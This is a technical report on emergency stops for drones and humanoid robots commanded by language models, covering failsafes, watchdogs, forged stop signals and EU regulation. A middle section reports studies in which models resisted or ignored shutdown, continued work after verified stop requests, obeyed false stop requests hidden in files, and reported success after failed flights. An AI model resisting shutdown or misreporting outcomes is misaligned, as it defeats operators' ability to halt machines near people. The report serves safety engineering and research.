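Unlike a wheeled robot, a drone falls when it loses power, so stopping a drone means choosing among several manoeuvres, most of which need working software. A remote stop also needs a radio link, and a stop request sent to the language model works only if the model obeys it. Evidence about these stops comes from autopilot manuals, simple physics and tests of language models. Most of those tests used software tasks, not robots.

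### A drone's options

PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* lists a drone's automatic responses in order of severity: hold position, return, land, stop the motors, and terminate the flight. Flight termination turns off all the controllers and can release a parachute. If two faults trigger different responses at once, the autopilot carries out the more severe one. For most faults, it first holds position for a set time so the pilot can take over.

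*Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV* (Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet, 2021) matches similar options to faults for a drone that delivers defibrillators over a city. *Failsafe Mechanism Design of Multicopters Based on Supervisory Control Theory* (2017) adds rules for when a returning drone should land instead. The table combines the rules from both papers with the main weakness of each option.

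| Option | When it is the safer choice | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold | The fault will probably pass, such as a brief loss of signal | Uses up the battery |
| Return | The link is gone, but the drone can navigate and has enough charge | Needs a working position estimate and a clear route |
| Land at once | The charge is too low to return, or a sensor or motor has failed | There may be a road, water or people below |
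| Motor cut | The drone is on the ground, has flipped during take-off, or is about to hit someone with its propellers | A flying drone falls |
| Flight termination with a parachute | The drone can neither keep flying nor land under control | Needs enough height, and the wind chooses the landing place |

A drone that lands gently in the wrong place can still kill people. Guerin and colleagues rate an accident involving road vehicles as worse than hitting a pedestrian, because it can kill several people, and a parachute doesn't prevent it. In *Vision-Based Risk Aware Emergency Landing for UAVs in Complex Urban Environments* (2025), drones that chose their landing site from camera images succeeded in 90 to 100 per cent of trials, compared with 45 to 86 per cent for drones that landed at random.

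*Drones that Think on their Feet* (2025) let a model that reads both images and text choose the emergency landing site. The model found a safe site in 15 of 20 runs, always an open rooftop. It landed on a highway twice, once with a vehicle in view, and twice chose a rooftop crowded with equipment. In the remaining run it mistook pipes for birds, rejected a clear rooftop because of them, and ran out of attempts. An operator who knows the route can avoid such mistakes by choosing the emergency landing sites before take-off.

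### How hard a drone falls

Without air resistance, a drone that loses its motors at height h reaches the ground at speed v with energy E:

v = √(2gh) and E = mgh

Here m is the drone's mass and g is 9.8 metres per second squared. A 2-kilogram drone falling from 100 metres hits the ground after 4.5 seconds at about 44 metres per second, with about 1,960 joules of kinetic energy. That is 65 times the energy of a 15-kilogram robot dog moving at 2 metres per second. Guerin and colleagues' 7-kilogram delivery drone, falling from its flight height of about 120 metres, would hit the ground at 48.5 metres per second with 8,230 joules. Air resistance lowers these figures, but not enough to make either fall safe for someone underneath.

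The drone also keeps moving sideways as it falls. At 10 metres per second, it would land about 45 metres beyond the point where the motors stopped, so a cut over an empty field can drop it on the road alongside. From 2 metres up, the same drone hits the ground with only 39 joules of energy, which is why a motor cut by radio was acceptable in DroneServer's netted cage.

On PX4, a pilot who hits the kill switch by accident can restart the motors by switching it back within five seconds. A drone falling from 100 metres would hit the ground before the five seconds were up. After two seconds it would have fallen 20 metres and be moving at about 20 metres per second, so the pilot would have to notice the mistake almost at once.

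A parachute that slows the same drone to 5 metres per second reduces the landing energy to 25 joules. But the descent from 100 metres takes 20 seconds, and a wind of 5 metres per second carries the drone 100 metres in that time. According to *Towards a New Paradigm of UAV Safety* (2018), the canopy or lines can also jam or tangle if the drone is tumbling. *Developing 3D Virtual Safety Risk Terrain for UAS Operations* (2023) notes that every parachute has a minimum deployment height and that the chance of success rises with altitude.

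PX4's disarm action stops a drone's motors without releasing its parachute. Flight termination can release the parachute but is off by default, so fitting one is not enough by itself.

### When the signal stops

A watchdog timer triggers a response when a regular signal stops. Drones use one to detect a lost radio link, since a stop command can't reach a drone that is out of contact.

ArduPilot's *GCS Failsafe* describes a watchdog that monitors the regular "heartbeat" messages a ground station sends to the drone. If none arrives for five seconds (the default), the drone can return, land or brake. A drone flying at 10 metres per second covers 50 metres in that time. When the link comes back, the drone stays in the failsafe mode until someone changes it, so the harness cannot resume an old task merely because the radio works again.

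How a watchdog responds to a lost link depends on its settings. ArduPilot's watchdog stays inactive if no ground station has ever connected. An operator can also set it to do nothing, or to let the drone continue a route it is already flying. Betaflight, another firmware, offers a harsher option: "disarm and drop". For fixed-wing aircraft, which can't hover, ArduPilot's *Advanced Failsafe Configuration* suggests circling for a minute or so and then flying home along a preset route.

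A hand-held controller has a similar gap. Until PX4 declares the controller lost, the drone keeps following the last stick position it received. The PX4 documentation therefore recommends a short timeout, although a very short one would trigger on every brief interruption.

A watchdog may also monitor the wrong computer. In the ArduPilot forum thread *Flight Controller Monitoring Heartbeat of Edge/Companion Computer*, a user had a laptop on the ground and a second computer on the drone, and could find no failsafe for the onboard computer. The answer was to give the two computers different identities and set the ground-station failsafe to monitor the onboard one. If the harness runs on the onboard computer but the failsafe monitors the laptop, the harness can crash without triggering the failsafe.

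Even a heartbeat from the right computer shows only that one program is still running. A harness may keep sending heartbeats while it waits for a model response that never comes. Giving each movement command an expiry time solves this. If the model fails after sending "Fly north at 3 metres per second for at most two seconds", the drone moves no more than about 6 metres, plus its braking distance.

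### False stop signals

An attacker can easily bring down a drone that obeys every stop signal. According to *Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* (2026), the first version of MAVLink can't check who sent a command. The second version lets the sender sign messages with a secret key shared with the drone, but signing is optional. *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (2025) reports that operators often leave signing off, in which case the drone can't tell whether a command came from its operator.

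*UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) notes that MAVLink has more than 300 commands, including one that can release a parachute. A false command to cut a drone's motors over a crowd would do more harm than most false movement commands.

A signature alone doesn't prevent every false stop. *Micro Air Vehicle Link (MAVLink) in a Nutshell* (2019) describes replay attacks, in which someone records a genuine command and sends it again later. A stop message also needs a timestamp or a sequence number so that the drone can reject old copies. The PROFIsafe messages in the Siemens humanoid cell were numbered this way.

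Cryptographic keys don't protect against jamming. *MAVSec* (2019) explains that blocking the signal puts the aircraft into its lost-link state. An attacker who can't forge a stop command can therefore still trigger the failsafe, so the failsafe has to be safe at any moment an attacker might choose. This usually allows returning home but rules out cutting the motors in flight.

Authentication can also block a genuine stop if the drone has the wrong key. One compromise is to require stronger authentication for more dangerous stops. For example, any of several people on a site might be able to make a drone hold position, but only the safety pilot could cut its motors.

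Wide access to a stop doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a man who became trapped at the bottom of an escalator near Boston in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them, and he died ten days later. Perez adds that an unnecessary press can also injure people, because it stops a moving escalator at once.

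### Stopping the model, the harness or the machine

People who call for an AI "kill switch" often mean a way to shut off the model. *AI Kill Switches* (Ji, Feldgoise and colleagues, 2026) explains that such switches can act at many levels, from blocking a single user's access to cutting a data centre's power, and that different organisations control them. For a robot, three of these levels matter most.

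| What someone stops | Who can usually stop it | What may continue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model | The company that runs it | The last command, and any program the model has already started |
| The harness | The robot's operator | A route already stored in the autopilot, or a separate program on the robot |
| The machine | A person with a button or radio control | The model and harness, which may send new commands after a restart |

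Suppose a model tells a drone to fly north at 3 metres per second, with no end time. If the provider then shuts down the model, the drone may continue north until it reaches a geofence or a watchdog detects that commands have stopped.

Providers sometimes withdraw models suddenly. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Perez recounts that Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and didn't restore Fable 5 worldwide until 1 July. A robot using Fable 5 in the middle of a task would have needed its own way to reach a safe state.

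A vision-language-action model may start a task even when its instruction is blank, so shutting down the language model that supplies its instructions won't reliably stop the robot arm. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) tested six trained versions of vision-language-action models. When the instruction was blank, they completed a task in 2.5 to 94 per cent of episodes, depending on the version. A simple interlock outside the model prevented all of these starts by holding the robot still whenever the instruction was blank, but it would have let through a meaningless instruction such as "xxx".

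The EU's AI Act requires a "stop" button or similar procedure that lets a high-risk system "come to a halt in a safe state". Perez objects that the law doesn't define a safe state or specify who may order the stop. A button that only disconnects the model would not bring a drone in flight to a halt in a safe state.

Perez also had two language models classify about 1,400 reports of harm from AI. In roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 cases kept for analysis, the models found no sign that anyone had stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but absent, the technical means were mostly missing in cases of physical harm, and the legal authority in cases of economic or social harm. The percentages are uncertain because they rely on models classifying published reports, but they suggest that a clearer law would not by itself enable people to stop many robots.

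### Whether models allow a shutdown

A stop can also fail because the model interferes with it. In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a language model controlled a robot dog and had to patrol a room containing a large red shutdown button. The dog's camera let the model see a person press the button. The model then interfered with the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials on the physical robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. Explicitly instructing the model to allow shutdown made interference less common but didn't eliminate it in simulation.

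With only ten physical trials, the true failure rate could be anywhere from 7 to 65 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). Still, the three failures show that a stop the model can affect may not work.

The demonstration followed a much larger study without robots. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models, which faced a shutdown before they had finished a simple task. Some models interfered with the shutdown in up to 97 per cent of trials, even when instructed not to. The wording and position of the instruction greatly affected how often models interfered. They were less likely to obey it when it was in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) than when it was in the user's message.

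Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a close copy of this test, run to find the cause. Gemini 2.5 Pro immediately complied with the shutdown in 7 per cent of 1,000 trials. The figure rose to 84 per cent when the model was warned that a shutdown might come and that it must allow one, and to 100 per cent when the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over the task. Given the clearer instructions, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time, even when told that the shutdown would wipe and replace them.

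The researchers concluded that the models had received two conflicting instructions with no clear priority between them. They regard this as a risk of accidents rather than evidence of a drive to survive. They also tried Palisade's clarified wording and found it less effective than their own, so an operator can't assume that an instruction that seems clear is clear enough. A perfect score in 1,000 trials is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 0.3 per cent, and the researchers don't claim that their wording would work elsewhere.

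In the comments on their post, one critic replied that clear instructions only suppress the behaviour case by case, because the reasoning behind it, that a model can't finish its task if someone shuts it down, applies to almost any task. Another commenter answered that the results show only an attempt to finish the task at hand, not a general wish to keep running. This disagreement matters for predicting how more capable models will behave, but it matters less for the safety of someone near a robot dog that doesn't stop.

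*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) gives four reasons not to treat the study by Schlatter and colleagues as strong evidence that future AI will resist shutdown when a catastrophe is at stake. The evidence comes from a single study of a single task, and that task involved no significant harm. Most of the resistance that remained after clearer instructions came from Grok 4, and Google DeepMind had removed the behaviour in the models it tested. Thorstad doesn't deny that some models resist in some situations, which is enough to cause concern about a robot's emergency stop.

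### Newer models and signed stop requests

The models in those studies are no longer current. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer ones on a wider range of tasks, which partly answers Thorstad's objection to relying on a single task. They inserted a stop request partway through recordings of coding work and counted the model as non-compliant if it postponed the stop, refused it or tried to continue working. In the main experiment of 63,000 tests, the model could check a digital signature to find out whether the request came from its trusted operator.

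With this check available, average non-compliance ranged from 0.8 to 3.6 per cent across the three sets of tasks. Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller test without signatures, and another in which they hid false stop requests in files and query results that the models read. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2, a set of tasks that models carry out by typing commands.

| Model | Ignored a genuine stop, signature check available | Ignored a stop, no signature check | Obeyed a false stop, no signature check |
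| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without signatures, models tended either to obey false stops or to ignore real ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually obeyed false stops but rarely ignored real ones, while Qwen never obeyed a false stop but ignored almost half of the real ones. A drone whose model behaved like Gemini might abandon its task because someone had taped a sign to a wall.

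Signatures made most models comply more often, but not always. Some models confirmed that a request was genuine and then carried on, often to finish their work. When Kimi K3 received a stop request about its computing budget, it wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". In 77 per cent of the non-compliant responses in runs without signatures, the model continued the task without refusing or postponing the stop, so a monitor that looked only for refusals would have missed them.

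These tests measured whether a model obeyed a stop request, not whether it would try to prevent one. None involved a robot, and the researchers blocked the commands that models proposed after the request. The models may also have recognised the situation as a test, and might behave differently in ordinary use. Two other language models rated how much the benchmark transcripts resembled an evaluation, and their average scores were about 0.95 or higher, where 1 means certainty.

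### Putting the stop out of the model's reach

A model may resist a stop because it has a tendency to preserve itself or because its instructions are unclear. In either case, engineers should put the stop where the model has no write access. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends shutdown mechanisms that operate outside an AI agent's reasoning and that the agent cannot tamper with. It also recommends trying milder interventions, such as slowing or pausing the agent, before full termination.

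Clear instructions to allow shutdown are still worthwhile, since they reduced interference in every study that tested them, but the stop should work without them. On a drone, the pilot's radio can send the stop signal directly to the flight controller. ModalAI treats commands from autonomy software as advisory and uses no machine learning in the flight-critical parts of its system.

The model must also have no access to the settings that control the stop. Setting one ArduPilot parameter to zero disables the ground-station failsafe, so a model with a general tool for changing autopilot settings could disable it by mistake. The allow-list should therefore exclude every failsafe setting. A confirmation step is not enough if the model can complete it by itself, as it can with DroneServer's confirmation code.

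A stop also depends on the operator who decides whether to use it. Biyani and colleagues point out that a model which persuaded its operator never to request a shutdown would pass their test. A model's mistaken report could also keep the operator from requesting one, since models commanding drones have reported success after failed flights. The operator therefore needs to see the machine directly, or through a camera and telemetry that don't pass through the model.

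## How the three safeguards work together, and how they fail together

A second safeguard can prevent harm that the first misses. In *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, Ramos Silva and Burke tested DroneServer and MAVLinkMCP, the simpler program they developed it from, with an order to fly far outside the permitted zone. MAVLinkMCP has no geofence, and the drone left the zone in 9 of 30 trials. With DroneServer, it stayed inside in all 110 trials.

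This benefit shrinks if one fault disables several safeguards at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Safeguards can also interfere with one another. Both problems are easier to find if the designer writes down what each safeguard may do.

The two example designs below are for a small drone that delivers parcels across a town and a humanoid robot that carries boxes in a warehouse. The language model cannot reset any layer in either design.

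### A delivery drone

| Layer | What it may override | What it does when its inputs are stale | Who resets it | What happens if it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sandbox around the model and harness | Any use of a file, network or function that is not on the allow-list | Ends the session if it can't confirm the sender's identity | The operator's engineer | The validator still checks every flight command |
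| Validator on the drone's second computer | New destinations, speeds and altitudes, but not commands to hold, return or land | Refuses take-off and new destinations | It resumes when fresh data arrives, but the operator must approve a new flight after three refusals in a row | The last command expires after two seconds, and the autopilot holds position and then returns |
| Autopilot with its own geofence and failsafes | Any command from the validator | Returns if the radio link drops, or lands if it has no position estimate | The operator, by radio | The pilot or the termination unit ends the flight |
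| Emergency stop, consisting of a pilot's radio and a termination unit with a parachute | Everything else | Prevents take-off if its self-test fails, and warns the pilot if a fault appears in flight | A technician, after inspecting the drone on the ground | Nothing is left to stop the drone, so its route must avoid crowds and busy roads |

The validator follows DroneServer's rule that nothing blocks a recovery command. The two-second expiry time limits how far the drone travels if the validator crashes. At 10 metres per second, the drone travels 20 metres before it starts braking and another 10 metres while braking at 5 metres per second squared, so the validator should approve a command only if the path is clear for at least 30 metres ahead.

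Landing is a poor response when a drone loses its position estimate, but the drone can't navigate home without that estimate. A descent from 50 metres at 2 metres per second takes 25 seconds, and a wind of 5 metres per second could carry the drone up to 125 metres in that time. A downward-facing camera that measures movement over the ground would reduce this drift.

### A warehouse humanoid

| Layer | What it may override | What it does when its inputs are stale | Who resets it | What happens if it fails |
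| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sandbox around the model and harness | The same as on the drone | The same as on the drone | The warehouse's engineer | The validator still checks every movement |
| Validator on a separate computer | Walking and arm commands that break a rule about speed, place or object | Refuses new movements, except to put down a load | It resumes when fresh data arrives, but a supervisor must approve more work after three refusals in a row | The last command expires, and the onboard controller brings the robot to a stand |
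| Onboard controller | Any command that exceeds its fixed limits or would upset the robot's balance | Slows down and stands still | A supervisor | The robot may fall, so barriers must keep people out of its reach |
| Emergency stop, consisting of buttons, a light curtain and a safety controller | Everything else | Commands a balanced stand | A person who has checked that the area is empty and presses a physical button | Barriers and distance are the only protection left |

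The drone's termination unit can stop the motors and release the parachute even if the autopilot has crashed, but the humanoid's safety controller can only send a stop request to the onboard controller, because the robot needs its balancing software to stay upright. In the humanoid cell that Ding and colleagues built, the program that received the stop message ran on the same onboard computer as the balancing software. If that computer fails, the robot can neither receive a stop message nor carry it out.

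### An illustrative calculation

Suppose the model sends a dangerous command in 1 mission in 100. The validator misses 5 per cent of these commands, and the emergency stop fails in 1 per cent of the cases that get past the validator. If the failures are independent, the chance of harm in one mission is

0.01 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.000005

or 5 missions per million.

Now suppose that in 1 mission in 1,000 the drone has a wrong position estimate, which defeats both safeguards. The validator approves a route through a building because it calculates that the drone is on the next street. The automatic stop doesn't trigger, because by the same calculation the drone is still inside its geofence. A distant pilot who relies on the displayed position may not notice either. The chance that a mission has both this fault and a dangerous command is

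0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001

or 10 missions per million. The total is about 15 per million, three times the figure for independent failures alone.

The assumed rate of position errors is a tenth of the stop's own failure rate. Ding and colleagues use the same proportion for hardware in their IEC 62061 calculation, where they assume that 10 per cent of dangerous failures in a redundant part of the system affect both channels at once. This is probably why the paired contactors have a failure rate five times as high in that calculation as under ISO 13849-1, which uses a checklist for common causes and requires a score of at least 65 points.

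The table shows how different changes would affect the result, in missions with harm per million.

| Change | Independent failures | Position errors | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| The validator misses 1% of dangerous commands instead of 5% | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| The stop fails in 0.1% of cases instead of 1% | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| A second kind of position sensor reveals nine in ten position errors | 5 | 1 | 6 |
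| The sandbox prevents half of the dangerous commands | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Staff switch off the stop in 5% of missions | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| A position error makes a command dangerous half the time | 5 | 500 | 505 |

A validator that is five times better reduces the total by only about a quarter, because it does nothing about position errors. The sandbox reduces both kinds of failure because it removes dangerous functions before either of the other safeguards is needed.

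The last row corrects the original calculation's optimistic assumption that dangerous commands are no more common when the position is wrong. A command such as "fly 50 metres north" may be safe from the position the model is using but dangerous from the drone's actual position. The position error would then both cause the danger and disable the protection against it.

### What independence requires

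Safeguards need separate sensors so that one wrong reading doesn't defeat them all. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* acknowledges that all its safety results assume correct telemetry. DroneServer checks destinations using the position the autopilot reports, so a false satellite signal could defeat both its geofence and the autopilot's. A second satellite receiver would help if the first broke, but the false signal could reach both. A camera or laser that measures movement over the ground has different weaknesses. In the warehouse, a light curtain can detect a person even if the humanoid's cameras and map are wrong.

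A drone's termination unit needs its own battery because the parachute may be needed when the main battery fails. Power loss is harder to handle in a humanoid because its motors need power to keep it standing. A backup battery could keep the robot balanced long enough to sit down, but would add weight and would not help if a motor failed.

The validator should run on a different computer from the harness, so that a program the model writes can't slow the validator down by using all the memory or processor time. Separate computers offer less protection if they share a network or an administrator's password. DroneServer relies on a private network for protection, and its developers acknowledge that an attacker who takes over one machine on that network has already got past this protection.

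Separate authors matter because people and language models repeat their own mistakes. Ramos Silva and Burke wrote DroneServer with AI coding tools, including Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, for the version they tested. The server also had to check commands from several models, including Anthropic's. A model that confuses two kinds of altitude when it flies a drone might make the same mistake when it writes the validator. An automated reviewer that had not written the code found defects, which the researchers fixed, but nobody outside the team reviewed or tested the software.

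Even separate authors can make the same error if they use the same wrong information. Documentation misled DroneServer's developers about battery charge, and two programmers working separately would have written the same faulty rule if both had trusted it.

Safeguards that share no hardware can still miss the same hazard. Sinha and colleagues give the example of switching off a building's electricity, which is safe only during scheduled maintenance. A validator that checks only speed and distance would let a humanoid robot press the switch, and a light curtain would not respond. The designer would have to put the switch out of the robot's reach or require a person to approve its use.

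To find shared causes of failure, an engineer can disconnect one sensor, power supply or computer at a time and record which safeguards stop working. Feeding in a wrong but plausible position is a better test than disconnecting the position receiver, since most systems detect a missing signal more easily than a false one.

### When one safeguard blocks another

A firewall meant to contain the model may also block the operator's stop command if both use the same network. The robot would keep working normally, so people might not notice the problem until someone pressed the stop button. The Siemens cell avoids this by sending safety messages continuously. If a firewall blocked them, the watchdog would stop the robot within about a second. The delivery drone's pilot uses a radio that doesn't pass through the model's network. Engineers should still test the remote stop after every change to the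 firewall.

A validator can also put a drone at risk by repeatedly refusing commands. Suppose hovering uses 4 per cent of the battery per minute, and the drone must turn back at 30 per cent to reach home with a reserve. If the validator refuses its route when the battery is at 50 per cent, the drone can hover for five minutes before it must turn back. A model that takes three seconds per attempt could send 100 unacceptable commands in that time.

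DroneServer could end the hover by itself only if it were managing the whole mission, in which case it would check the aircraft about every two seconds. If a model is flying the drone step by step, the autopilot's low-battery failsafe has to end the hover. On the GPS-guided aircraft in DroneServer's real flights, that failsafe was set to land, which is reasonable in a netted cage but could put a delivery drone on a road. In the design above, the drone should return after the third refusal, while it still has enough charge.

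DroneServer also shows how an emergency stop can conflict with a validator. Its developers exempted emergency landing and return from the confirmation step so that nothing would delay a stop. But the same tool's motor-cut mode also required no confirmation, and GPT-5.2 used that mode in the simulated attack. The aircraft was on the ground with its motors off, so nothing moved. The developers first scored that trial as a pass but now count it as a failure.

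The same tests exposed a conflict between two of the server's own checks, in which an altitude limit could have hidden a breach of the geofence. Testing each check alone might not have revealed the conflict. The developers corrected the fault on 19 August 2026.

### Stopping with a load

Ding and colleagues warn that stopping the humanoid while it is handling an object may leave that object in an unknown state. The robot might be holding a box securely, or the box might be slipping. A 4-kilogram box that falls 1 metre lands with about 39 joules of energy, more than a 15-kilogram robot dog has when moving at 2 metres per second.

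A load also makes the robot harder to stop. If the robot weighs 35 kilograms and holds the box 40 centimetres in front of its own centre of mass, the combined centre of mass moves forward by about 4 centimetres, so the robot can't brake as hard without tipping over.

The gripper should therefore stay closed when it loses power, and the stopping program should account for the load's weight. After a reset, the harness should discard the old plan and make the model look at the box again. Otherwise the robot may try to place a box that it has already dropped.

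A drone that lowers parcels on a line has a similar problem. If it holds position, the parcel may hang at head height, and if it lands, it may come down on the person reaching for the parcel. The operator has to choose a response for each stage of the delivery. Raising the line and climbing is probably best while the parcel is in the air, but releasing the line may be better once the parcel is on the ground.

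### When staff switch off the protection

Frequent false stops give staff a reason to disable the protection. If a light curtain needlessly stops the humanoid ten times in an eight-hour shift and each reset takes two minutes, the warehouse loses 20 minutes of work. A supervisor under pressure may tape over the sensor or leave the system in maintenance mode.

There seems to be no published case of this with a robot commanded by a language model. The Siemens study does not help estimate the risk, because it leaves the results of its planned count of false triggers to a later study. The calculation above suggests that the effect could be large. Switching off the stop in only 5 per cent of missions raises the harm from independent failures sixfold, from 5 to 30 per million.

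Making the stop harder to disable would solve only part of the problem. The operator should also record every false stop and find its cause, such as a light curtain placed where passing carts break the beam. If technicians need to work with the protection off, the onboard controller can limit the robot to a very low speed until they restore it.

### EASA's draft guidance

European aviation authorities have not yet settled what a drone like this must have. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published draft AI guidance, Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper, on 3 June 2026 and accepted comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The draft is not binding. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (mefby, 2026), a personal essay on the draft's opening chapters, quotes EASA's statement that the draft "does not constitute at this stage definitive or detailed guidance".

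Ramos Silva and Burke report that the draft classes a large general-purpose model as an off-the-shelf component, because the user can't control how its developer designed it. Under the draft, the model may be used only up to development assurance level D, the lowest level that carries any requirements, and may not contribute to any hazard worse than a slight reduction in safety. They conclude that an operator could not base any safety claim on the model. The claim would have to rest on a monitor and a stop beneath it, both developed to an appropriate standard.

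This condition is hard to meet. A designer who does not rely on the model's good behaviour has to assume a dangerous command in every mission. With the earlier figures, about 1,500 missions per million would then end in harm. To return to 15, the designer would need a hundredfold reduction both in position errors and in combined failures of the validator and emergency stop.

For its highest level of automation, the draft describes an "operational oversight system" that is independent of the AI in both function and technology. This system monitors the AI, limits or overrides it, and alerts the operator. DroneServer limits the model but doesn't alert anyone. When it intervenes, it mostly refuses commands, whereas a system built to the aviation standard F3269 switches to a recovery function. When the validator in the delivery drone design refuses a command, it would have to send an alert over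 a link that doesn't depend on the model.

EASA is also writing rules that, unlike the concept paper, would be binding. Its first proposal dates from 10 November 2025, according to its paper for a September conference of aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). The proposal covers AI that assists people or works with them, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). As of 10 September, EASA had not yet published its responses to the comments or issued a second proposal, which would apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

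Small drones in Europe currently normally need approval for a particular operation, not certification of their design. The operator assesses the risk using an accepted method called SORA, and the result determines what evidence the authority expects about the drone and its operation.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The Machinery Regulation, by contrast, is binding law and covers industrial robots such as the warehouse humanoid. It applies from 20 January 2027. Intertek's *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out* described that date as fixed, though it did so before the EU adopted an amendment in July 2026.

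That amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is also binding, and took effect on 27 July, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). It moves the main technical requirements for high-risk AI in machinery from the AI Act into the Machinery Regulation, so the AI Act's requirement for a stop button will probably apply to the humanoid through machinery law.

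Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* criticises this change because people can be injured or killed when AI that protects them fails. Moving a requirement to another law doesn't necessarily weaken it, but manufacturers may have to comply with the regulation before they know the detailed AI requirements, which Intertek expects to follow in delegated acts (secondary legislation from the European Commission). The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises that manufacturers may rely on suitable standards developed under the AI Act until specific machinery standards are available. They must still assess the risks against current technical standards.

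Manufacturers can assess most machinery themselves. Baker McKenzie (2025), another law firm, explains that an outside body must take part in the assessment for six high-risk categories. Two of these cover safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", either in a separate safety component or built into a machine. For a built-in system, the rule applies to that system but not to the rest of the machine. IBF Solutions reports that four industry associations asked for these two categories to apply later, so a manufacturer should check their dates in the amended text.

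These categories favour simple safeguards. A language model that chooses which box to move doesn't perform a safety function if the validator and emergency stop work without it, and a validator made of fixed rules doesn't use machine learning. A learned monitor or a language model that judges safety might need outside assessment. Much depends on whether "self-evolving" includes a network that stops learning before sale, which the phrase itself leaves unclear.

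The humanoid's stop raises the same question, because the robot can't stop safely without its balancing software, which may be a trained neural network. If that software counts as part of the safety function, an outside body would have to assess a component for which Ding and colleagues found no established failure rate.
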